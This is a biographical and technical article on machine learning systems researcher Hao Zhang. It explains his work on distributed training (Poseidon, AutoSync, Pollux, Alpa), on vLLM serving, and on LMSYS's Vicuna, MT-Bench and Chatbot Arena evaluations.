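# The career of Hao Zhang, machine learning systems researcher and co-founder of LMSYS

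## Education, doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and work at Petuum, 2008 to 2020

Hao Zhang is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego. He builds software for training, running and evaluating large artificial intelligence models. He co-founded LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares the answers of language models.

Zhang researches machine learning systems, the software and hardware used to train and run models. Up to 2020, he worked mainly on how to train a neural network on many machines at once without leaving most of them idle while they wait for data from the others.

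### Training on many machines

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer uses adjustable values, called parameters, to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers. Training adjusts these parameters repeatedly. In each round, the network takes a batch of examples, say 32 photographs, and computes a prediction for each one, working from the first layer to the last. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The program then works backwards from the last layer to the first (backpropagation) to compute a gradient for each parameter, a number that measures how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. It uses the gradients to shift all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, then starts on the next batch.

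Training a model on one graphics processor (GPU) can take weeks. Data parallelism shortens this by giving every machine a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. The machines compute gradients separately but have to combine them before the next round, or their copies of the model would diverge. One way to combine them is through a parameter server, a shared store that receives the machines' updates and gives them the current model. The store is usually split across several machines, each holding some of the parameters.

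*Poseidon* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) uses AlexNet, an image classifier with 61.5 million parameters, to show how the network can limit training across several machines. A GPU of the time processed a batch of 256 images in a quarter of a second, and so produced about 240 million gradient values per second. If eight such machines train together and each also stores an eighth of the parameters, every machine sends seven eighths of its gradients to the others and fetches seven eighths of the parameters back. It handles the same amount again as a server to the other seven. Each machine's traffic therefore totals 840 million numbers per second, or more than 26 gigabits per second, while ordinary Ethernet carried 1 or 10. A faster GPU widens the gap because it produces gradients sooner, while the network's capacity stays the same.

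### From Guangzhou and Shanghai to Pittsburgh

Well over a hundred researchers publish under the name Hao Zhang; the computer science bibliography dblp lists this one as *Hao Zhang 0025*. According to his August 2023 curriculum vitae, Zhang took a bachelor's degree in computer science at South China University of Technology from 2008 to 2011, with an early-graduation honour for the top 1 percent, and a master's at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from 2011 to 2014. During his master's he interned at Microsoft in Shanghai, as a software engineer, and at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing.

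In 2014 he began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Eric Xing, a professor of computer science. His PhD is in robotics, from the university's Robotics Institute, although his thesis does not involve robots. It is mistakenly described as a PhD in computer science in later biographies, including *Hao Zhang*, a profile by Snowflake, the data company he joined in 2023. This is probably because the institute is part of the School of Computer Science. He presented his thesis proposal on 21 November 2019, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Parallelism Could Be Adaptive, Composable and Automated* (2019), and defended the thesis in September 2020. Xing chaired the committee. The university listed the other members as Gregory Ganger and Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon, Jinyang Li of New York University and Christopher Ré of Stanford.

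### Petuum

Petuum began as a research software framework, which grew out of several years of work by Xing's group, the Sailing Lab, on parameter servers and managing traffic between machines. Zhang was building on it before the company existed. *Poseidon* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2015) describes a first version of his training system as a layer on top of Petuum, released with Petuum 1.0 in January 2015.

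Xing, Ning Li and Qirong Ho founded Petuum as a company in July 2016. Ho, who had finished his doctorate under Xing in 2014, became its chief technology officer. Xing explained the move to Spice (2017), in *Spinoff's Platform Helps Tackle Large Machine Learning Problems*: "We reached a point where we couldn't go further without capital investment." Petuum first raised $15 million in venture capital. In October 2017 it raised another $93 million in a round led by a SoftBank subsidiary, and by then it had more than 50 researchers and developers, as Spice (2017) reported in *CMU Spinoff Petuum Receives $93M in New Round of Funding*. Petuum wanted to sell a platform that would let companies without specialists, such as those in manufacturing and health care, build machine learning applications and run them on whatever hardware they had.

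Zhang joined in the month of the launch. His CV lists him as a consultant from July 2016, tech lead from May 2017, director of scalable machine learning from December 2017 and research scientist from January 2020. According to his UC San Diego homepage, he was on leave from the doctorate from 2016 to 2020. He therefore did much of his thesis research while employed at the start-up, and his papers from those years list both affiliations.

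It is less clear when he left Petuum. His CV gives January 2023 as the end of the research scientist post, well into his postdoctoral work at Berkeley, while his homepage, the Snowflake profile and NVIDIA's *Hao Zhang* all give 2021. A July 2021 paper still lists him under both Petuum and Berkeley. A loose affiliation after 2021 would explain the two dates, though that is a guess.

### Poseidon

The 2015 version of Poseidon made AlexNet train 4.5 times faster on eight machines than on one. The 2017 paper, with Zhang as first of ten authors, refined the same two ideas and extended them to 32 machines.

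Poseidon's first idea is to send gradients over the network while the GPU is still computing others. A simple data-parallel program computes the gradients for every layer, sends them all at once, and then waits for the new parameters. The network is idle during the computation, and the GPU is idle during the communication. But each layer has its own parameters, and backpropagation reaches the last layer first. Once that layer's gradients are computed, nothing in the earlier layers can change them. Poseidon therefore sends them immediately, while the GPU moves on to the layer below, and does the same at every layer. The paper calls this wait-free backpropagation. It helps most with networks such as VGG19, an image classifier of the period, where the top layers account for about 90 percent of the communication time and the bottom layers for about 90 percent of the computing time.

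This hides the traffic without reducing it, and a slow network has too much traffic to hide completely. The second idea makes the messages smaller, layer by layer. In a fully connected layer, where every input feeds every output, the parameters form a table of M rows and N columns. The gradient from a single example is a table of the same size, but it is the product of a list of M numbers and a list of N numbers, so a machine can send the two lists and let the receiver multiply them. For a layer of 4096 by 4096, the machine sends 8,192 numbers per example instead of 16.8 million.

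There is a catch. Gradient tables from different examples add up to one table, and a parameter server can exploit this, but the pairs of lists do not add up to one pair. Each machine has to send a separate pair for every example in its batch, and send it to every other machine. Which method is cheaper thus depends on the size of the layer, the batch size K, and the numbers of workers (P₁) and servers (P₂). The paper works the sum for eight machines, each of them both worker and server, a batch of 32 per machine and a layer of 4096 by 4096:

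| Method | Numbers sent and received per machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter server, machine acting only as a worker | 2MN | 34 million |
| Parameter server, machine acting as worker and server | 2MN(P₁ + P₂ − 2)/P₂ | 58.7 million |
| Broadcasting the pairs of lists | 2K(P₁ − 1)(M + N) | 3.7 million |

Broadcasting transfers one-sixteenth as many numbers as the arrangement in which every machine does both jobs. This advantage would disappear with 512 examples per machine, because the third formula grows with the batch and the second does not. For GoogLeNet, a smaller image classifier, the parameter server requires less communication. GoogLeNet's only fully connected layer measures 1000 by 1024, and on 16 machines with batches of 128, the formulas give about 7.8 million numbers for broadcasting and 3.8 million for the parameter server. Poseidon therefore used the parameter server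 for that layer. It chooses the method for each layer before training begins, because all the quantities in the formulas are known by then. Convolutional layers, whose gradients do not split into lists, always use the parameter server.

On 32 machines with one GPU each, Poseidon trained the image classifier Inception-V3 31.5 times faster than one machine could. Google's TensorFlow, with its own distributed mode, reached a speedup of 20 according to the paper's abstract but only 10 according to its evaluation section. Only the abstract's figure fits the claimed improvement of 50 percent. The gap was wider on a version of VGG19 with 229 million parameters, where TensorFlow on 32 machines could be slower than on a single machine, while Poseidon reached a speedup of about 30. With the Caffe framework on the same model, better timing alone gave a speedup of 21.5, and the choice of communication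 method raised it to 29.5. That choice added little on GoogLeNet and the ordinary VGG19 when the network was fast. It mattered on 10-gigabit Ethernet, where 16 machines training the larger VGG19 reached a speedup of 15.5 with Poseidon and 4 with a plain parameter server.

Most of these figures are for images processed per second, and higher speed would mean little if the model learned less from each image. But Poseidon's messages are exact, so the training itself does not change. On ResNet-152, another image classifier, the error fell to the same level in the same number of passes through the data on 16 machines as on 32. A rival method that compressed each gradient value to a single bit did worse on a small test network, with an error still at 0.5 after 3,000 rounds, compared with 0.3 after 1,000 for Poseidon. The comparison with TensorFlow is dated in one respect, because it used an early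 release that stored each table of parameters whole on one server and so overloaded whichever server held the largest. Using Poseidon also took little added code, about 150 lines inside Caffe and 250 inside TensorFlow.

### The thesis

Poseidon set the pattern for Zhang's doctorate. In an earlier qualifying talk at Carnegie Mellon University, he had criticized existing systems for applying one communication method to every model, although any one method suits only some of them. His thesis, *Machine Learning Parallelism Could Be Adaptive, Composable and Automated* (Zhang, 2020), starts from a remedy he calls adaptive parallelism, which gives each building block of a model the technique that fits its mathematical properties. The first part of the thesis collects systems built on this principle and reports gains of 2 to 10 times "in their applicable scenarios". The abstract of his thesis proposal,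 published by Carnegie Mellon, had made the bolder claim of an order-of-magnitude gain across a diverse set of models.

The second part covers how a programmer could express such choices without writing a new system each time, and gives two answers for different settings. Cavs, the one for a single machine, handles networks whose shape changes from example to example. For instance, a network that reads sentences along their grammar applies the same small function to every word and then to every phrase, in an order that depends on the sentence. A framework that expects one fixed plan of computation cannot express this well, and one that makes a new plan for each sentence can take longer to plan than to compute. In *Cavs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), the user writes the small function once and supplies the structure of each sentence as data. The scheduler then finds the places across the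 whole batch where the inputs are ready and runs the function on all of them together, which is how a GPU works best.

Cavs trained nearly ten times faster than two specialised competitors, TensorFlow Fold and DyNet, on tree-shaped networks, but was only as fast or slightly faster on networks of fixed shape. Zhang and Shizhen Xu contributed equally to the 2017 paper, and Xu is the first author of the version that appeared at the USENIX technical conference in 2018.

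AutoDist is for training a model across many machines. It describes a training strategy as a set of separate decisions for each part of the model, such as whether to split a table of parameters, where to put the pieces, and whether to send them through a parameter server or directly between GPUs. Existing techniques are particular combinations of these decisions, and a user can mix techniques. Petuum released AutoDist as open-source software for TensorFlow, and it later became part of the CASL (Composable, Automatic and Scalable Learning) toolkit.

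The third part of the thesis presents AutoSync, a program that chooses among these combinations automatically. In *AutoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues treat the choice as a search for the strategy with the shortest time per round, given a model and a cluster. Trying every candidate on real machines would be impractical, so AutoSync estimates how long each would take. It starts with simple formulas for computing time and communication time, and takes the larger of the two as the time for the round. It then runs the most promising candidates on the real cluster and uses the measured times to train a small neural network, which ranks further candidates to select the next ones to run. To avoid unpromising strategies, the search follows two rules of thumb from systems engineering, which are to spread the load evenly over the machines and to merge only messages from neighbouring parts of the model.

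After 200 trial runs, AutoSync found strategies that were 1.2 to 1.6 times faster than systems tuned by experts, on models that included the language model BERT. That speedup is modest next to Poseidon's, but the expert-tuned systems were a stronger baseline. The trial runs are also worthwhile only if they save more time in training than they take, which is doubtful for a model trained only once. The paper acknowledges this and tests whether an estimator trained on a small model or cluster can serve a larger one, with promising results. The conference's summary of the reviews, NeurIPS's *AutoSync* (2020), described the results as impactful and saw room for improvement in "scope and quality". Zhang shares first authorship with Yuan Li, then an intern at Petuum.

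AutoSync does not cover model parallelism, the splitting of one model across several processors. Zhang continued the thesis work in that area at Berkeley, with a system named Alpa.

### Pollux

All these systems speed up a single training job. A company or university usually has many jobs competing for the same GPUs and must decide how many each job gets. *Pollux* (Qiao, Choe and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. Aurick Qiao, who was at both Petuum and Carnegie Mellon, led the project.

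Most schedulers ask the user how many GPUs a job needs. Some choose for the user by predicting throughput, the number of examples that the job processes per second. Throughput can mislead, though. More GPUs are useful only with larger batches, and a larger batch often teaches the model less per example. Pollux therefore ranks its options by training goodput:

training goodput = throughput × efficiency

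efficiency = (φ + M₀) / (φ + M)

M₀ is the batch size with which the user started the job, M is the batch size under consideration, and φ, the gradient noise scale, measures how much the gradients of single examples vary around their average. A larger batch averages out this noise, so it wastes little computation when φ is large, but the extra examples are mostly redundant when φ is small. As a hypothetical example, suppose a job starts with batches of 128 and would run at four times the throughput with batches of 1,024. If φ is 1,000, the efficiency is 0.56 and training progresses 2.2 times as fast. With φ at 10,000, the efficiency rises to 0.92 and the speedup to 3.7. In real training φ tends to grow by a factor of ten or more, so the same job can make good use of many more GPUs towards its end than at its beginning.

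Two programs put this into practice. PolluxAgent runs alongside each job. It measures φ and the time per round, and sets the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each correction) for the GPUs the job currently has. Every 30 seconds it reports how goodput would change with more or fewer GPUs. PolluxSched reads the reports from all jobs once a minute and redistributes the GPUs. It scores each possible allocation by how much faster every job would run than with an equal share of the cluster, and an adjustable setting controls how much one job may be slowed to speed up another. Moving a job means stopping and restarting it, which takes between 15 seconds and two minutes, so PolluxSched lowers an allocation's score for each job it would move. Even so, the average job moved every seven minutes and lost about 8 percent of its running time to restarts.

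The main test used 64 GPUs and 160 jobs, with submission times modelled on the busiest eight hours in a record of a Microsoft cluster. The average job took 0.76 hours under Pollux, against 1.2 hours under the scheduler Tiresias and 1.5 under Optimus, a saving of 37 and 50 percent. The researchers had tuned every job by hand for both competitors and had given Optimus each job's running time in advance. Without the tuning, the savings rose to 73 and 72 percent. These larger figures depend on an assumption about how ordinary users set up their jobs, so the smaller ones are safer to rely on. Microsoft's record did not identify the models, so the team filled in six of its own, and 72 percent of the jobs were small. In a simulation of rented cloud machines, Pollux cut the cost of training an image classifier by 25 percent compared with a system based only on throughput, but the training took 6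 percent longer.

Pollux won the Jay Lepreau best paper award, which Zhang lists among his honours, at OSDI, a leading conference on operating systems, in July 2021. Zhang had been a first author on Poseidon and AutoSync, but on Pollux he was sixth of eight, after Qiao, Sang Keun Choe, Suhas Jayaram Subramanya, Willie Neiswanger and Ho, and before Ganger and Xing. He was fourth of six on the first version, from August 2020, according to dblp.

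## Postdoctoral work at Berkeley with Ion Stoica, 2020 to 2023

Zhang moved from Petuum to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral researcher with Ion Stoica, a computer science professor who co-founded the software companies Databricks and Anyscale. There he worked on how to split one model across several processors automatically, a problem AutoSync had left out. He later contributed to vLLM, a program for serving trained language models.

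### RISELab and the Sky Computing Lab

Berkeley does much of its computer systems research in labs that run for about five years and are then replaced by new ones. The AMPLab produced Apache Spark, a program for processing large amounts of data on many machines. Its successor was RISELab (Real-time Intelligence with Secure Execution). According to Linux Today's *Open-source oriented RISELab emerges at UC Berkeley to make apps smarter*, RISELab worked on applications that respond to their surroundings securely and in real time, and its backers included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Sky Computing Lab followed in 2022, according to the venture capital firm Lightspeed. Stoica became its director, and it aimed to free customers from dependence on a single cloud provider. Zhang was a postdoc at Berkeley when the Sky Computing Lab replaced RISELab.

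Stoica's group was known for open-source software that people outside the university used. One example is Ray, which runs a Python program across many machines. In *Ray by Anyscale joins PyTorch Foundation*, Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica (2025) trace Ray to graduate students who needed to run their AI algorithms on clusters of processors.

Zhang's 2023 CV dates the postdoc from August 2020, a month before he defended his thesis, to July 2023. His UC San Diego homepage and the Snowflake profile both give 2021 to 2023. The later start date may leave out a period when he was also still employed at Petuum.

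At Berkeley he worked on a communication library for Ray, which he presented at the Ray Summit in 2021. It provides collective operations, in which a group of processors exchanges data at once. In an all-reduce, for instance, every processor contributes its gradients and receives the sum, without a parameter server. He also taught two conference tutorials with Stoica and the doctoral students Zhuohan Li and Lianmin Zheng. The one at KDD in 2021 covered automatic distributed training on Ray, and the one at ICML in 2022 covered training and serving "big models".

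### Models too large for one processor

Data parallelism requires every processor to hold the whole model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take 350 GB, while NVIDIA's A100, a leading GPU of the time, had at most 80 GB of memory. Training needs even more memory for the gradients and the intermediate results of each layer.

One remedy is to split individual operations across GPUs. Most of a model's work is multiplying a table of data by a table of parameters. Two GPUs can each store half the columns of the parameter table and compute half the columns of the result. But if the next operation needs complete rows, the GPUs have to exchange their halves first, and a deep model requires many such exchanges in every round of training.

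Engineers can also split the model into stages, with the early layers on one GPU and the later layers on another. The GPUs then communicate only to pass results between stages. The drawback is that the second GPU sits idle until the first has finished. Splitting the batch into microbatches reduces this idle time, since the first GPU can start on the next microbatch while the second works on the previous one.

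The best systems combined these methods with data parallelism, but experts had to design the combination by hand for a particular model and cluster.

### Alpa

*Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) finds the combination automatically. It appeared at OSDI, the conference that had honoured Pollux a year earlier. Zhang was third of twelve authors, but a note on the paper credits Zheng, Li and Zhang with equal contributions, so he jointly led the work. Joseph Gonzalez, another Berkeley professor, and Stoica were listed last, the usual place for senior researchers. Eric Xing, Zhang's doctoral adviser, was also an author.

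Alpa's design starts from the fact that, in a typical cluster, GPUs exchange data much faster within a server than between servers. Splitting an operation causes heavy traffic, so Alpa tends to do that among GPUs with fast connections. Stages exchange little data, so they can sit on different servers. Data parallelism counts as a way of splitting an operation, because it divides the examples in the batch among the GPUs.

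This gives two searches, one inside the other. The inner search takes one stage and one group of GPUs, and picks a way to split every operation in the stage. Choosing the cheapest split for each operation separately would not work, since it might leave the data in a layout that the next operation cannot use without a costly conversion. The search therefore minimises a total:

cost of a stage = communication within each operation + layout conversions between connected operations

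Alpa leaves computing time out of the sum it minimises, because all the permitted splits divide the heavy work evenly. It estimates the time each communication takes by dividing the number of bytes by the speed of the connection. This gives an integer linear program, a problem of choosing yes-or-no values to minimise a sum, which Alpa solves with a standard solver.

The outer search decides where to cut the model into stages and how many GPUs each stage gets. For B microbatches, it minimises

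total time = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_S) + (B − 1) × t_max

where t₁ to t_S are the times that the S stages need for one microbatch, and t_max is the longest of them. The sum is the time for the first microbatch to pass through all the stages. After that, finished microbatches emerge only as fast as the slowest stage allows. Suppose three stages take 3, 3 and 6 milliseconds and there are 16 microbatches. The total is 12 + 15 × 6 = 102 milliseconds. With three stages of 4 milliseconds it would be 72, for the same amount of work.

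Alpa solves this by dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. It sets a limit on t_max and works backwards from the end of the model, recording the best way to divide the remaining operations among a given number of stages and GPUs. It then repeats this with other limits. Alpa gets each stage's time from the inner search, which it runs for each candidate stage on each candidate group of GPUs. Doing this for every cut would take far too long in a model with thousands of operations, so Alpa first merges neighbouring operations into a small number of layers. For the largest GPT model in the tests, the whole procedure took 40 minutes, compared with more than 40 hours without such shortcuts.

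The researchers tested Alpa on eight Amazon servers with eight GPUs each, and enlarged the models as they added GPUs. On language models built like GPT-3, with up to 39 billion parameters, Alpa matched Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's specialised system, and was slightly faster in several cases. The researchers had tuned Megatron-LM by searching for its best settings. Alpa's plans closely resembled those settings but also divided the parameter updates among the GPUs, which explains the small lead.

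The gap was much larger on GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its sub-networks. Alpa trained it 3.5 times faster than Microsoft's DeepSpeed on two servers and 9.7 times faster on four. DeepSpeed performed well on a single server, but it could not divide this model into stages, so with more servers its heavy traffic had to cross the slow links between them. The 9.7-fold speedup therefore reflects that missing feature more than the quality of Alpa's search.

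Wide-ResNet, an image classifier, is a better example of the value of automation because its layers differ greatly in their demands and nobody had designed a plan for it by hand. Alpa achieved 80 percent of the ideal speedup on four servers, where simpler automatic methods ran out of memory or were slowed by communication. On 16 GPUs, it divided the model into three stages with four, four and eight GPUs, using data parallelism in the first two and a much less obvious split in the last. The simpler methods were restricted versions of Alpa that stood in for other automatic systems. The team did not run two of the main rivals, FlexFlow and Tofu, because FlexFlow lacked necessary operations and Tofu was not public.

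Alpa does not guarantee the best plan overall. Its outer search ignores the time spent sending data between stages, which is usually short, and the user has to choose the number of microbatches. It also requires the size of every table in advance, which rules out the changing networks that Cavs handled.

Alpa nonetheless comes closer to the aim of Zhang's thesis than the systems in the thesis do. Unlike AutoSync, it covers model parallelism as well as data parallelism. It relies mostly on cost formulas and a solver, and the programmer only has to add one line above the training-step function.

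### vLLM and PagedAttention

Woosuk Kwon, another of Stoica's doctoral students, led the work with Zhuohan Li on vLLM, a system for serving trained models. Kwon's *PagedAttention & vLLM for Efficient LLM Inference* begins with a demonstration from autumn 2022 of OPT-175B, Meta's open model of about GPT-3's size, and notes that serving was slow and expensive. Even with a 13-billion-parameter model, one A100 could handle less than one request per second.

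Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generate their answers one token at a time. For each new token, the model's attention layers use information from all the earlier ones. Each earlier token has a key, a list of numbers used to compute how much weight the token receives, and a value, a list of numbers that the layer averages using those weights. Keys and values stay the same once the model has computed them, so the server keeps them in a store in GPU memory called the KV cache.

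It takes up a great deal of room. For the 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the sum for a single token:

2 (key and value) × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 800 KB

The parameters occupy 26 GB of a 40 GB GPU, which leaves about 12 GB for the cache, or 15,700 tokens. That limit determines how many requests the GPU can process together, and therefore its throughput, because the GPU reads all the parameters from memory at every step regardless of the number of requests.

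Earlier systems stored each request's cache in one continuous block of memory. Because the length of an answer can't be known in advance, they reserved enough memory for the longest one the model allowed. If that maximum is 2,048 tokens, a request with a 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer uses 120 MB of the 1.6 GB set aside for it, or about 7 percent. Only seven such requests fit on the GPU. The team found that the systems used between 20.4 and 38.2 percent of their cache memory for actual tokens.

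PagedAttention uses a solution from operating systems, which divide memory into small pages of equal size and give a program more pages as it needs them. The pages can be anywhere in memory, because a table records where each one is. vLLM likewise divides the KV cache into blocks of 16 tokens. The request in the example gets seven blocks for its prompt, and another whenever the last one is full. It ends with ten blocks, or 160 places for 150 tokens. Only the last block can have wasted space, and the same GPU now has room for 98 requests of this length.

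Blocks also let answers share memory. If a user asks for several answers to one prompt, each answer's table can point to the same blocks for the prompt. vLLM copies a shared block only when it needs to write to it for one of the answers. Sharing saved 6 to 10 percent of cache memory for several independent answers to short prompts, and 38 to 55 percent for beam search, which develops several candidate answers side by side and keeps the most probable.

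vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems at the same latency. The main competitor was Orca, which already let requests join and leave a batch after every token. Orca was not public, so the team wrote its own versions. One of them received the true length of every answer in advance, which no real system could have. vLLM still sustained 1.7 to 2.7 times that version's request rate on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The advantage shrank for the 175-billion-parameter model with short texts, because the GPUs had plenty of memory for the cache and computing speed became the limit. Kwon, Li and colleagues advertised a gain of up to 24 times in their launch announcement in *vLLM*, but that was over Hugging Face's general-purpose library, a much weaker baseline.

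Looking up scattered blocks made the attention step itself 20 to 26 percent slower than in NVIDIA's FasterTransformer. In *vAttention*, Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) later argued for a rival design, mainly because of this slowdown. They measured vLLM's own attention code at up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, a fast attention program. They also objected that developers have to rewrite attention code to support paging, so users wait longer for new, faster versions. By July 2024, according to vLLM (2024), the project had combined FlashAttention-2 with PagedAttention, which makes the objection about speed much weaker but not the one about rewriting code.

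Zhang's role was much smaller on vLLM than on Alpa. He was eighth of the paper's nine authors, listed just before Stoica. In the launch announcement, the vLLM team thanked him for connecting vLLM to FastChat, the software behind Chatbot Arena, which many of the same people had begun that spring. They reported that the switch halved the number of GPUs needed for that traffic. Zhang had moved to UC San Diego by the time the paper appeared in October 2023 at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference.

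vLLM has since outgrown the university. The PyTorch Foundation (2025), which also hosts the PyTorch machine learning framework, took it in as a project in May 2025. By May 2026 it had more than 2,000 contributors, according to Mo (2026), in *Building Open Source Inference Serving Systems*, the dissertation of one of its leaders. Several of the creators and maintainers have founded a company around it, Inferact, with Gonzalez and Stoica. It had raised $150 million by January 2026, as Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Inferact Launched*, announced. The software remains open source, and vLLM's *Governance Process* gives overall direction to five lead maintainers: Kwon, Li, Simon Mo, Kaichao You and Robert Shaw. Zhang is not among them, nor among the twelve project leads who plan its development.

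## Co-founding LMSYS and what became of its projects, 2023 to 2026

In Zhang's last months as a postdoc at Berkeley, the people around him, who had been building systems for other people's models, released a model of their own. Meta had opened LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers in early 2023, and a Stanford group had built a chatbot named Alpaca from it. On 30 March 2023, a team of twelve released Vicuna, another chatbot built on LLaMA, with a free online demo. The team became LMSYS, short for Large Model Systems.

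LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), lists nine students: Wei-Lin Chiang, Zhuohan Li, Zi Lin, Ying Sheng, Zhanghao Wu, Zhang, Lianmin Zheng, Siyuan Zhuang and Yonghao Zhuang, although Zhang had held a doctorate for more than two years by then. Gonzalez, Stoica and Xing were the advisers. Zhang and Zheng were the project's two contacts, and they had also led Alpa with Li. Yonghao Zhuang, by then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, had been Zhang's undergraduate intern in 2021. Sheng came from Stanford and Lin from UC San Diego, while Xing connected the group to Carnegie Mellon and to MBZUAI, a university for artificial intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

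LMSYS describes its origin as a collaboration of these five universities and names no individual founders, so the closest available list is the Vicuna team. Zhang's homepage and Snowflake profile both call him a co-founder. Around April 2024, his homepage also said that he ran LMSYS, which it called a non-profit. LMSYS was a non-profit only informally until September 2024, about a year and a half after Vicuna, when it became a legal entity with tax-exempt status in the United States. It relies on donations of money and computing time from companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Google Cloud.

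### Vicuna

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples that show the desired behaviour. The Vicuna team taught the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT by fine-tuning it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. The team computed the loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, and the model could read 2,048 tokens at a time, four times as many as Alpaca. Training took one day on eight A100 GPUs and cost about $300 instead of $1,000, because the team rented spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time.

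The title of the announcement claimed "90%* ChatGPT quality". To get this number, the team used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, to help write 80 questions in eight categories. It then showed GPT-4 pairs of answers, one from Vicuna and one from another chatbot, and asked for a score out of ten for each. The totals were:

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
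|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

This is a weak test. In the table, Vicuna's 80 answers scored between 638 and 704 points, depending on which model's answers GPT-4 compared them with. A ratio of such scores is also not a percentage of quality. By the same arithmetic, LLaMA, which had not yet been trained for conversation, had 74 percent of Vicuna's quality. GPT-4 had also helped write the questions, and the team had not yet checked its marks against human opinion. The team warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code, and an asterisk in the title led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but the 90 percent figure circulated more widely than that note.

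### MT-Bench and the language model as judge

The group published its answer in June. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied how closely GPT-4's verdicts match people's, and gave the method the name the field now uses, LLM-as-a-judge. MT-Bench again has 80 questions, but people wrote them, and each has a second part that depends on the first. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

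Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85 percent of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. These figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers were swapped. With ties included, agreement on the first-part questions fell to 66 percent between GPT-4 and people and 63 percent between people, where guessing would give 33 percent. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70 percent for closely matched models to almost 100 percent for very unequal ones. The result therefore supports using GPT-4 as a much cheaper substitute for an average human judge, but not for separating two models of nearly the same standard.

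The team looked for biases too, and found several:

- **Position.** Given two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept to its verdict after a swap only 65 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude-v1 managed 24 percent and mostly preferred whichever answer came first. The remedy is to ask twice and declare a winner only if both verdicts agree.
- **Length.** The researchers took 23 answers containing a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91 percent of cases, GPT-4 in 9 percent.
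- **Its own answers.** GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25 percent higher. The data were too few to settle whether this was favouritism.
- **Mathematics.** GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. The failures fell to 3 when it first wrote its own solution and then used that as a reference.

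Vicuna-13B scored 6.39 out of 10 on the new questions, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, scored 7.94. Vicuna's score was therefore 80 percent of GPT-3.5's, down from 92 percent on the earlier test, though the two tests were graded differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The gap was widest in mathematics, where Vicuna won 18 percent of its comparisons and GPT-3.5 won 64 percent.

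In one experiment in the same paper, fine-tuning the smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, almost the 6.00 it reached with the full set. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, compared with 47.1 with the full set. This suggests that a model can learn a style that the GPT-4 judge scores highly without learning much else. The team concluded that developers need both kinds of test.

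Zheng, Chiang and Sheng were joint first authors, and Zhang was eleventh of thirteen. The method spread quickly. *FairJudge*, a 2026 paper on making language-model judges more consistent, places MT-Bench at the start of a line of work that later included models trained specifically for judging.

### Chatbot Arena

The same paper introduced Chatbot Arena, a test with human judges and no fixed questions. A visitor types any prompt and gets two answers, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The website reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. The prompts are new each time, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test.

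Votes began to arrive in April 2023. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 from 90,000 people, on more than 50 models, according to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*. Counting wins would not give a fair ranking, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. The group first used Elo ratings, the system known from chess, and later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives better estimates. It assigns each model a rating R and assumes that

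probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer then finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. The 400 comes from chess and only sets the size of a point. Suppose A leads B by 100 points. The exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is 0.56, and 1 / 1.56 gives A a 64 percent chance of winning the vote. If B leads a third model, C, by 100 points, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76 percent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. The method can therefore rank models that faced different opponents.

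Chiang and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing pairs that favours those where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. Chiang and Zheng contributed equally as first authors. Zhang, now at UC San Diego, was eighth of the eleven authors.

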